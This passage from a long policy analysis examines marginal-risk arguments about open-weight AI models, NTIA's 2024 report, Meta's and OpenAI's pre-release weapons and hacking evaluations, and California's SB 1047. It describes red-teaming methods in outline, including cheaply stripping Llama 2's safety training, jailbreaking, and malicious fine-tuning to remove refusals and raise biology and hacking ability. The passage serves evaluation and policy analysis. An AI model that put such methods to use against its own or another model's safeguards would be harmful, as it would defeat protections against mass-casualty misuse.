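Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who wanted rules. They said governments should fund research that is independent of developers, and could consider further measures once that research had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. They also wanted sufficient justification for rules that weigh heavily on open developers. This default is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but harder to defend for open weights, which a developer can't withdraw if the evidence arrives late. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework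 was not a complete guide to release decisions. It can't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Meta's comment

Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023, so it had an interest in the review. In its March 2024 comment, Meta cited the framework and told NTIA that a marginal-risk analysis was needed to identify the risks specific to open models. Meta did not go through the six steps, but it gave one worked example, phishing, which is the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software.

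The phishing example is well argued. Criminals wrote phishing emails long before chatbots, and an email does harm only when somebody acts on it. Multifactor authentication therefore helps whether a person or a model wrote the message, and language models are good at spotting phishing. But phishing is also a convenient choice, because the defences are cheap, widespread and independent of the model. The argument doesn't extend to biological weapons without evidence about the defences there, and the comment offers none. It also doesn't discuss fake intimate images, for which the same framework had led to an unfavourable finding, although that finding concerned image generators and not text models like Llama 2.

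Meta argued that open models were not necessarily riskier than closed ones and were generally safer, because thieves or insiders can leak closed weights, users can get round the safeguards on a hosted model, and outsiders find and report flaws in open models. It acknowledged that it can't patch an open model as it would ordinary software, and that a skilled developer may be able to strip out the safety guardrails. It also knew of no technique for regaining control of released weights that a determined and well-resourced opponent could not overcome. It said it therefore focused on assessing models before release and learning from the wider community afterwards.

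Meta wrote a single sentence about Llama 2 and CBRN weapons in its comment, stating that it had conducted "specific tests" of whether its models could facilitate the production of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It did not describe the tests, name a baseline or give a result, and referred readers to the Llama 2 research paper. More than 350 people had taken part in its wider red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The comment lists specialists in eleven fields, from cybersecurity and election fraud to creative writing, but none in biology or chemistry. Meta added that it had engaged outside experts on chemical and biological risks for future releases.

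The comment contains an argument about CBRN and a report that tests took place, but no finding. It is therefore not a developer assurance like the one OpenAI had published two months earlier, and NTIA could not have checked it as one.

Meta also argued that mandatory benchmarks were "premature" and likely to go out of date, because the science of measurement was immature and experts did not agree on how to evaluate certain risks. It asked the government to develop common standards first and to fund the new US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models. But if the risk cannot yet be measured well enough to write a rule, Meta also lacks the measurements to support its claim that the risk is small. Its position is consistent only if the absence of good measurements counts in favour of release, and NTIA had to decide whether it does. When NTIA asked commenters to name the most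 severe risk, Meta answered that it was the United States restricting open models while other countries did not.

### How NTIA applied the framework

Commenters on all sides accepted the idea of marginal risk. NTIA listed more than a dozen who endorsed it, including Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They drew different conclusions from it. GitHub said the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", while Johns Hopkins used the same concept in a comment warning about biological models.

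NTIA then adopted a stricter definition. Kapoor and colleagues had let the analyst compare an open model with closed models, with older technology or with some other relevant baseline. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions together:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
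3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that developers have already released.

Suppose a new open model gives a novice much more help with a weapon than a search engine does. If a closed model gives the same help just as readily, the risk does not meet the first condition. If last year's open model gives nearly as much help, most of the risk does not meet the third. When the baseline includes earlier open models, small increases in risk from one model to the next can add up unnoticed.

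The third condition is still sensible, because a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Banning a new model that adds nothing to them would achieve very little. NTIA said this condition mattered most for proposals to restrict weights. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

The more serious difficulty was that most researchers study models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged that their results provide relatively little information about the next release. It wrote that without better research and monitoring, evidence to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. A restriction on that model would then be largely useless.

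### The sentence about uplift

NTIA described the risk as uncertain in most of its discussion of weapons, but in its *Public Safety* chapter it wrote of the tasks involved in CBRN activity that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with open sources on the internet. Anyone arguing against a rule could quote that sentence as a US government finding, so its source matters.

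The footnote to the sentence gives no study in support. It gives a counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The claims around it have different sources:

| Claim in the CBRN passage | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Language models can produce dual-use information and act as laboratory assistants | RAND's red-team study |
| How much open models add to search engines and closed models "remains unclear" | RAND's red-team study |
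| No current model offers uplift over the internet | None in support; AlphaFold as a "counterpoint" |
| Earlier evaluations may not cover all the models that matter | RAND's red-team study |
| Making a weapon also takes expertise and laboratory equipment | A paper on the limits of AlphaFold's predictions |

The drafters most likely had RAND's null result in mind and overstated it. Even if the footnote had cited RAND's study, the sentence would have gone well beyond the evidence. The study covered only biological attacks and tested two chatbots from 2023 with their safeguards on, which is a poor basis for a claim about every model in July 2024, including open ones.

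The counterexample, AlphaFold, predicts protein structures that no search engine could supply. That doesn't show that it helps anyone make a weapon, but if NTIA thought it relevant enough to be an exception, "no current models" was wrong as written. NTIA's sentence makes more sense if it covers only chatbots. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA treats biological design tools separately because they might create new information, whereas language models mostly provide information that is already available.

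NTIA cites neither OpenAI's trial nor Meta's tests of Llama 2 in the footnotes to the CBRN passage. The nearest link is that NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues for their framework, and they had cited OpenAI in a footnote. That indirect link is too weak to show that NTIA relied on a developer's finding.

The recommendation also probably did not depend on the sentence. In its summary of risks and benefits, NTIA listed the effect of open weights on access to CBRN weapons as a question it could not answer, and it based its advice on that uncertainty. If it had established that no model offered uplift, it could have said that the present risk was low. Others could still use the sentence, and Representative Zoe Lofgren soon cited the report in the debate over California's SB 1047.

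### What users can do to a model after release

The Johns Hopkins comment pointed out a weakness in any low-risk finding about an open model. Its example was Evo, a model of DNA and other biological sequences from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had further trained it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, a group that infects humans. These viruses are not themselves the worry, but the comment cited the case to argue that a developer's choice to leave a dangerous ability out of a model "is far from final" once the weights are public.

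NTIA accepted much of this. It cited a study in which researchers removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. It also expected the gap between the costs of customising and training a model to keep widening, citing a projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that by the late 2020s or early 2030s the most advanced models could take 1,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4. An attacker who could never afford to train such a model might cheaply adapt one that someone else had released.

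A pre-release test of an open model therefore has to cover the versions a capable user could make from it as well as the one the developer publishes. Neither RAND's study nor Meta's comment included evidence of that kind. NTIA said that nobody yet knew how the danger of modifying open models compared with that of jailbreaking future closed ones (tricking them into ignoring their safeguards), and it called for more research.

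The objection is limited because removing a refusal doesn't give a model knowledge it never had, and in 2024 there was little evidence that the underlying knowledge was enough to matter. NTIA also pointed out that pathogens and chemical agents have to be physically produced, so controls on materials might reduce the risk more than controls on models. But the 2024 evidence was soon out of date, as Zhang's 2026 results for novices showed.

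### Conditions for restricting weights later

NTIA advised against restrictions but proposed a plan for detecting when they might become necessary. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a risk crossed its threshold. To gather this evidence, NTIA wanted the government to encourage independent or official audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority, because the abilities of closed models indicate what open ones will soon be able to do. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers release the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. Meta had called required benchmarks premature, so NTIA did not simply adopt the industry's position on this point.

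Restrictions would be considered once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. They could range from licensing or hosted-only access to a complete ban on distribution. NTIA said that such measures would burden the open-model community and should require significant evidence of risk. It did not define "substantially" or "significant", so these terms are as open to interpretation as "material uplift" in some developers' own policies.

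An appendix shows how the government might decide what to restrict if AI enabled more people to make a weapon. Its table combines the training a person would need when using the model with the difficulty of getting the materials, and each cell lists what the government might restrict. "Models" means open weights and access to certain classes of closed models. "Fine-tuning" means further training of closed models on sensitive data, which the government could restrict through security controls.

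| Source of the materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
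| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. The grid still differs usefully from the argument over null results, because an official using it would first ask who could make a weapon with the model's help and would use expert red-teaming to find out. A trial too small to detect a difference between two groups would not answer that question, so it could not by itself place a model in the safer columns.

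The plan depended on there being enough time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, thought the interval was shrinking because open developers had once needed about 28 months to approach a leading closed model, but Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight. Meta said a general estimate was impossible.

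Within that interval, officials would have to notice the new ability, test it, agree on a response and find the legal authority for it. They could also miss relevant models if they followed the executive order's definition, which covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA noted that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had already outperformed a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. It also said that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

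## Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss: developers' tests before releasing open weights

NTIA's advice left developers free to decide when to publish a model's weights, so developers' pre-release tests became an important source of evidence about each new open model. Meta published such tests for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and OpenAI published a more demanding study of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Both companies concluded that release would add little risk. Meta's weapons tests compared people using its model with people using only the internet, while OpenAI's mainly compared its model with other AI models.

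### Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

Senators had already heard a debate over whether open models reveal anything new. On 13 September 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues hosted a closed forum on AI, which more than two-thirds of senators attended. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

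The exchange very probably took place, though the evidence for Zuckerberg's reply comes from two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, cited in a Washington Post report that the Press Herald republished. Meta declined to comment. Harris's organisation confirms that he criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* relays a later Politico account in which Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search and people in the room laughed. This second-hand version deserves less weight.

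This evidence doesn't settle whether Harris or Zuckerberg was right. Harris's demonstration suggested that Llama 2 would answer dangerous questions once its safeguards were removed. To show that the answers mattered, an expert would have had to check that they were accurate and that a search engine couldn't supply them. Zuckerberg's reply was a claim about marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to what the internet already poses. Finding the same facts through Google is some evidence for his claim, but a chatbot can also put facts in order and answer follow-up questions, so only a controlled trial could test the claim properly.

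The exchange is also poor evidence of influence on policy. Zuckerberg was not arguing against a particular bill, and he agreed in his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), that Congress should engage with AI "to support innovation and safeguards". Everyone at the table raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should intervene. Senators could not question the speakers during the morning session, which Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about to reporters.

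### Meta's weapons study

Ten months later, Meta published tests of Zuckerberg's claim on a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model's technical paper, describes a study in which teams of two wrote plans for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Each team had either two low-skilled people with no formal training or two moderately skilled people with some training and practical experience in science or operations. The teams had six hours, whereas RAND's teams had seven weeks.

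The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded. This setup gave them more help than a chatbot without tools would have, and was closer to what a capable attacker could build from open weights.

Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3.1, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B versions and of the chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with weapons specialists, it judged there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

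The strength of the null result depends on the number of teams, because each pair writes one plan and receives one score. OpenAI would have needed 64 people per group to detect a moderate effect, whereas this study would have needed 64 teams per group, or 256 people in all. The separate analyses are weaker evidence still, since each covers only some of the teams.

Meta's wording also changed between documents. The technical paper reports no "significant" uplift. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta's post for a general audience, says the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". "Meaningful" describes the size of an effect, so this claim is stronger than a null result alone can support. Meta did not say in the post how large an effect would have counted as meaningful.

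### Meta's hacking study

Meta reported its cybersecurity tests in more detail. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no specialism in security. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

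| Participants | Change in phases completed with Llama 3 | Average time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds |

Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack even with the model's help.

Comparing people with themselves can make a study more sensitive, because differences in skill between participants matter less. With 31 people at each skill level, the smallest change that such a design can reliably detect is about

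(1.96 + 0.84) / √31 ≈ 0.5

standard deviations of the change from one session to the next. That is better than OpenAI's 25 experts per group could do. But results varied so much between people that Wan and colleagues warned that they could detect only large effects.

The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Everybody used the model second, so practice in the first hour could have made it look more helpful than it was. Starting half the participants with the model would have balanced out this effect. But some second sessions ran into people's scheduled meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because observers wanted complete output. Both would have made the model look less helpful. Wan and colleagues listed all three problems.

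They also described the uplift for novices and experts as "negligible". That is reasonable for the experts, but the best estimate for the novices was a gain of more than a fifth, with a lot of uncertainty, so "inconclusive" would have been more accurate.

Meta's other cybersecurity tests did not use human attackers. In 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, the model found open ports but never managed to exploit a weakness. In a test of spear-phishing, which is fraud aimed at a specific person, Llama 3 405B tried to deceive victims played by another language model. Human graders rated its persuasiveness at an average of 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for the open model Mixtral 8x22B.

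Wan and colleagues concluded from the phishing scores that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models already available to the public, but also said it could help scale up moderately convincing phishing campaigns. Both can be true if competing models are just as useful to fraudsters. Meta nevertheless said in its post that it had detected no meaningful uplift in "all of the evaluations". That claim combined comparisons with search engines and with other chatbots.

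### Whether Meta tested the right version

The week after the release, the Center for AI Policy objected that Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The Center said Meta seemed to have tested only "the safest version" of Llama 3.1, the one it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. It pointed out that Llama 2's safeguards had been removed cheaply, which NTIA had also noted.

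The objection is wrong about phishing. Wan and colleagues ran that test on "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3, which had no safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The objection is stronger for the hacking study. They describe those results as "without guardrail mitigations", but the guardrails they recommend in the same passage are separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Removing those filters does not remove the model's own training to refuse. On biological weapons, the Center said it saw no evidence that Meta had tested the model with the guardrails removed.

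A year later, OpenAI researchers made the same main point as the Center. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the Llama 3 paper as an example of a release in which the developer studied only the version it published. They say that such developers estimate harm from how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, which is a little unfair to Meta because it had also run studies with human participants. They were also describing a competitor's work.

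How much this weakens Meta's findings depends on how often the model refused. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the students' version refused at least once in about a tenth of conversations. If Llama refused that rarely, removing its safeguards would probably have changed the results little. If it often refused, as one of the chatbots in RAND's study did, the teams' plans would partly reflect Meta's safety training, which an attacker could remove.

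Even a test of the helpful-only version would miss any abilities that an attacker added through further training.

The Center for AI Policy gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily, but cited the gap in the tests as a reason for Congress to set minimum safety standards. The Center's own model legislation would have regulated Llama 3.1 fairly lightly. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, enough to require registration and basic benchmark tests, but below the 10²⁶ at which a developer would need a licence.

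### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it tested how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without noticeably reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

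The imagined attacker has technical skill, specialist data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much more capable than the people considered in Meta's weapons study, who had low or moderate skill and used the model through an interface.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

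To judge whether gpt-oss reached "High" capability, OpenAI mainly compared it with o3, a closed model the company had already rated below that threshold. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two scored about the same in outside tests by SecureBio. The hacking version scored below o3 on everything except the hardest exercises, attacks on whole simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either area.

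Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After the extra training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. With web browsing, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model in SecureBio's tests. Without browsing or extra training, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests. The exception was a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, on which gpt-oss was significantly better than all three, even before the extra training. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance the frontier.

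The comparison with open models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same extra training. That makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible. The finding that gpt-oss falls below the "High" threshold is less secure, because it depends on OpenAI's rating of o3. If o3 was below "High", gpt-oss should be too, since it generally does no better. But o3 was close to the threshold, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology and chemistry.

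The term "worst case" also overstates what any such study can show. A team that tries to make a model dangerous can establish only a minimum for how dangerous it could become, since another team with better data or tools might get further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their specialist training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also found that a safeguard built into the original training seemed to have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

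### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI invited outside groups to review the study, including the evaluation organisation METR, which published its own account. OpenAI said it asked reviewers to examine its methods and results rather than repeat the work because this kind of training takes a lot of resources. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. It sent 17 recommendations and later checked whether the published paper had followed them.

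OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and better ways of drawing out or measuring dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result.

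Within those limits, the review improved the study. METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the training and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. Readers need this information to judge the objection to Meta's tests, and OpenAI published several results for the version trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it could decide whether a model counted as "High". An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

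OpenAI said that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to 8, probably because METR counted one important request, for clear criteria for deciding when a model is "High", as only partly met. OpenAI first replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them.

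Outsiders could therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not the threshold it said the model had stayed below. METR had also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reported that this had not changed its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft. This was useful outside scrutiny for a voluntary review, but a regulator with legal powers could have demanded the thresholds.

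### When the baseline moves

Small marginal risks can add up quickly. Suppose every new open model gives attackers 5% more help than the best open model before it, and every developer considers 5% too little to matter. After *n* releases, attackers have 1.05ⁿ times as much help as they had at the start. Ten releases increase it by about 63%, and the fifteenth brings it to more than double the starting level, even though no developer has exceeded its own limit.

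The arithmetic illustrates a real weakness in the method, although nobody can measure help to attackers that precisely and many releases don't beat the best existing model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risky models already available. Each developer would report 5% against a post-AI baseline, while a comparison with a pre-AI baseline would show the 63%. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

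Measurement error makes it riskier to compare a new model only with the previous best. Wallace and colleagues noted that some of their results had confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so they often could not tell whether two models differed. A developer could therefore honestly report "no clear difference" at each release while the true level of risk kept rising. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not reach a dangerous level unnoticed. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds matter because its question about "High" capability was a check on absolute risk.

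The leading closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open model is about six months behind them. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July 2025. If the gap is the same for biology, open models reached ChatGPT Agent's level around the start of 2026.

### Beam and the open models of 2026

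In November 2026, Reflection rated its open-weight model Beam "Limited", at the low end of its risk scale, for biological, chemical and cyber risk and for loss of control. Under the company's policy, that rating means no material change "relative to comparable open-weight models", so the baseline already includes the risk from existing AI models. For biology, the *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with twelve other open models. One of them is gpt-oss-120b, so Reflection's baseline includes a model that OpenAI thought in 2025 might add a little risk.

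One of the biology tests covers laboratory work with human pathogens that could be used as weapons. Beam scored highest of the 13 models with 61%, followed by GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. Each model answered 100 questions three times, so the gap is one correct answer in 300, and Beam adds nothing measurable beyond GLM-5.2. But all 13 models scored at least 48%, well above the 31% that SecureBio gives as a reference point for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. These tests measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack, but a rating based on the gap between models would stay the same however far all of them moved beyond the experts.

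Reflection also used the small trial to compare Beam with Kimi K3. It gave 20 people without scientific training, ten with each model, five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

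The trial could not support that conclusion, because it had no internet-only group. The zeros are still somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that most novices could not get a workable plan from either model in an afternoon. But if a tenth of users can make progress, a trial with ten people per model has about a one in three chance of including none of them. The one high score also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

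### If equivalent models already exist

The best reply to the moving-baseline argument is that withholding one model achieves very little once similar models are available. An attacker who can't download Beam will download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, while researchers and businesses lose a useful model. This reply is sound but limited, and it depends on evidence such as OpenAI's finding that rivals already matched gpt-oss on most biology tests.

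The argument applies only if the existing models are equivalent, and a benchmark score leaves out some of what an attacker would care about, such as how easy a model is to run and retrain, which Wallace and colleagues mention. Reflection says that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many similar models need to run. If so, Beam could make the same abilities cheaper to use, and comparing test scores would not show that difference.

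The reply also can't justify the first open release to reach a dangerous level, because no equivalent would exist yet. And it concerns a single developer's choice. Each company can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little, even if restraint by all of them would change a lot. Such collective problems are a standard reason for a rule that binds everyone. American legislators would have difficulty binding everyone, though, because the three open models in OpenAI's main comparison all came from Chinese companies, which could go on releasing weights whatever Congress decided. The reply is therefore a better argument against a national ban on releasing weights than against a duty to test models and report the results against a fixed baseline.

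### Who used the tests

The companies most clearly used these findings in their own decisions. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, and Reflection used its trial as one input to Beam's biological risk rating. Where no law governs a release, the developer relies on its own assurance when deciding whether to release the model.

The test results are less closely tied to arguments about regulation. Meta announced the Llama 3.1 results in a post that also promised to keep advocating open access as the industry standard, but it did not use them there to argue against any particular rule. Reflection promised to release evaluation tools that policymakers and others could review and use. In these documents, the Center for AI Policy argued most directly from a test result to legislation, citing the weaknesses of Meta's tests as a reason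 for Congress to set binding standards.

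## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to placing binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. It passed both chambers easily, with a 32–1 vote in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI and RAND had published their null results a few weeks before Wiener introduced the bill, and Meta published its tests of Llama 3.1 while the Assembly was considering the bill. Opponents could therefore have cited low-risk findings, but they seldom did.

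### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) set out the main duties in its June analysis. Before training such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol specifying which tests it would run. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

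Critical harms included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting on its own, if the act would be a serious or violent felony for a person.

No model then in use was large enough for the bill to cover. The committee wrote that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for coverage. Llama 3.1, which Meta released a month later, used less than two-fifths of that amount. The committee asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely," but it still called the bill a strong framework for oversight. Supporters could accept every reassuring result about existing models and still support the bill, because they wanted developers to test the next ones.

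### An exemption that rested on the developer's own judgement

Until June, the bill would have given a developer's assurance about its model direct legal force. A developer that determined its model had no "hazardous capability" could claim a "limited duty exemption", which lifted the bill's later requirements.

The test required the developer to have reasonable assurance that the model had no such capability and would not come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. To meet that standard, a developer would probably have needed something like the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI did on gpt-oss a year later. The null results from OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and Meta's weapons study would not have been enough.

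The test also included a version of marginal risk. A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The baseline excluded covered models that had failed to qualify for the exemption, so a developer couldn't justify its model by citing a rival's dangerous one. But it included smaller models and exempt models, so each exemption could have made the next one a little easier to get.

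The weakness was that the developer made the determination itself. It had to certify the result under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but the bill did not yet require an outside audit.

The committee gave two reasons for removing the exemption. Developers had to decide before training a model whether it qualified, when there was nothing to test. And the bill treated models above the size threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from all its requirements.

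The first reason came from the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce had described a "catch-22" in which a developer could not train a model without the determination and could not make the determination without training the model. The timing was a real defect, but the Chamber overstated the consequences. In May, it had signed a letter with SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and eight other groups explaining that a developer without an exemption had to comply with the bill's safety requirements. Such a developer could therefore still train the model. The committee responded to the Chamber's complaint by placing the full set of duties on every developer of a covered model, which the Chamber's members can't have wanted.

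Part of the marginal-risk test survived in a different form in the committee's amendments, which excluded harms from information that a model provides "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". This exclusion was close to Mark Zuckerberg's reply at the Senate forum that people could find the same material online. The committee thought the wording was imperfect, partly because it did not account for online information that came from another advanced AI model. Wiener promised to keep working on it. The wording also did not specify how easy information had to be to find to count as "accessible", so the exclusion might have covered scattered public facts that a chatbot had organized.

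### Anthropic's amendments

The bill changed again in August, mostly at Anthropic's request. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state not to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they would decide what to put in it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company was liable.

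Wiener accepted some of these changes, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The table below shows how the main provisions changed.

| Provision | Spring 2024 | After the June amendments | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a developer's finding that its model is safe | Lifts most duties | Lifts no duties | Lifts no duties |
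| Standard for the developer | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory, but developers need not adopt the recommendations |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Division under a new Board of Frontier Models | Board without the Division; some powers go to the Government Operations Agency |
| Perjury for false certification | Yes | Yes | No |

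The August changes are the clearest case of regulatory forbearance before the veto, because legislators weakened the bill after a developer urged them to. In its letter, Anthropic also offered something like a low-risk finding, writing that present-day AI systems were "in most cases not yet capable of such harm" and describing catastrophes as "still hypothetical".

But Anthropic's argument depended little on these remarks. It opposed early enforcement mainly on the grounds that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Senior staff had spent months drafting its own policy, it said, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency, it argued, might easily require the wrong things. That argument would hold even if the danger were immediate. Anthropic also told legislators, in the same sentence as its reassurance about existing systems, that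 there was a strong likelihood that systems would be capable of such harm in the near future. It used that forecast to argue that companies needed regulatory incentives to invest in safety.

### From OpenAI's trial to a letter from Congress

The best-documented case of a developer's study reaching a legislator involves Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her source was the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that had proposed the marginal-risk framework.

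The claim had passed through several hands:

1. In January, OpenAI published its GPT-4 trial.
2. In February, Kapoor and colleagues cited that trial and RAND's study in their footnote on biological attacks.
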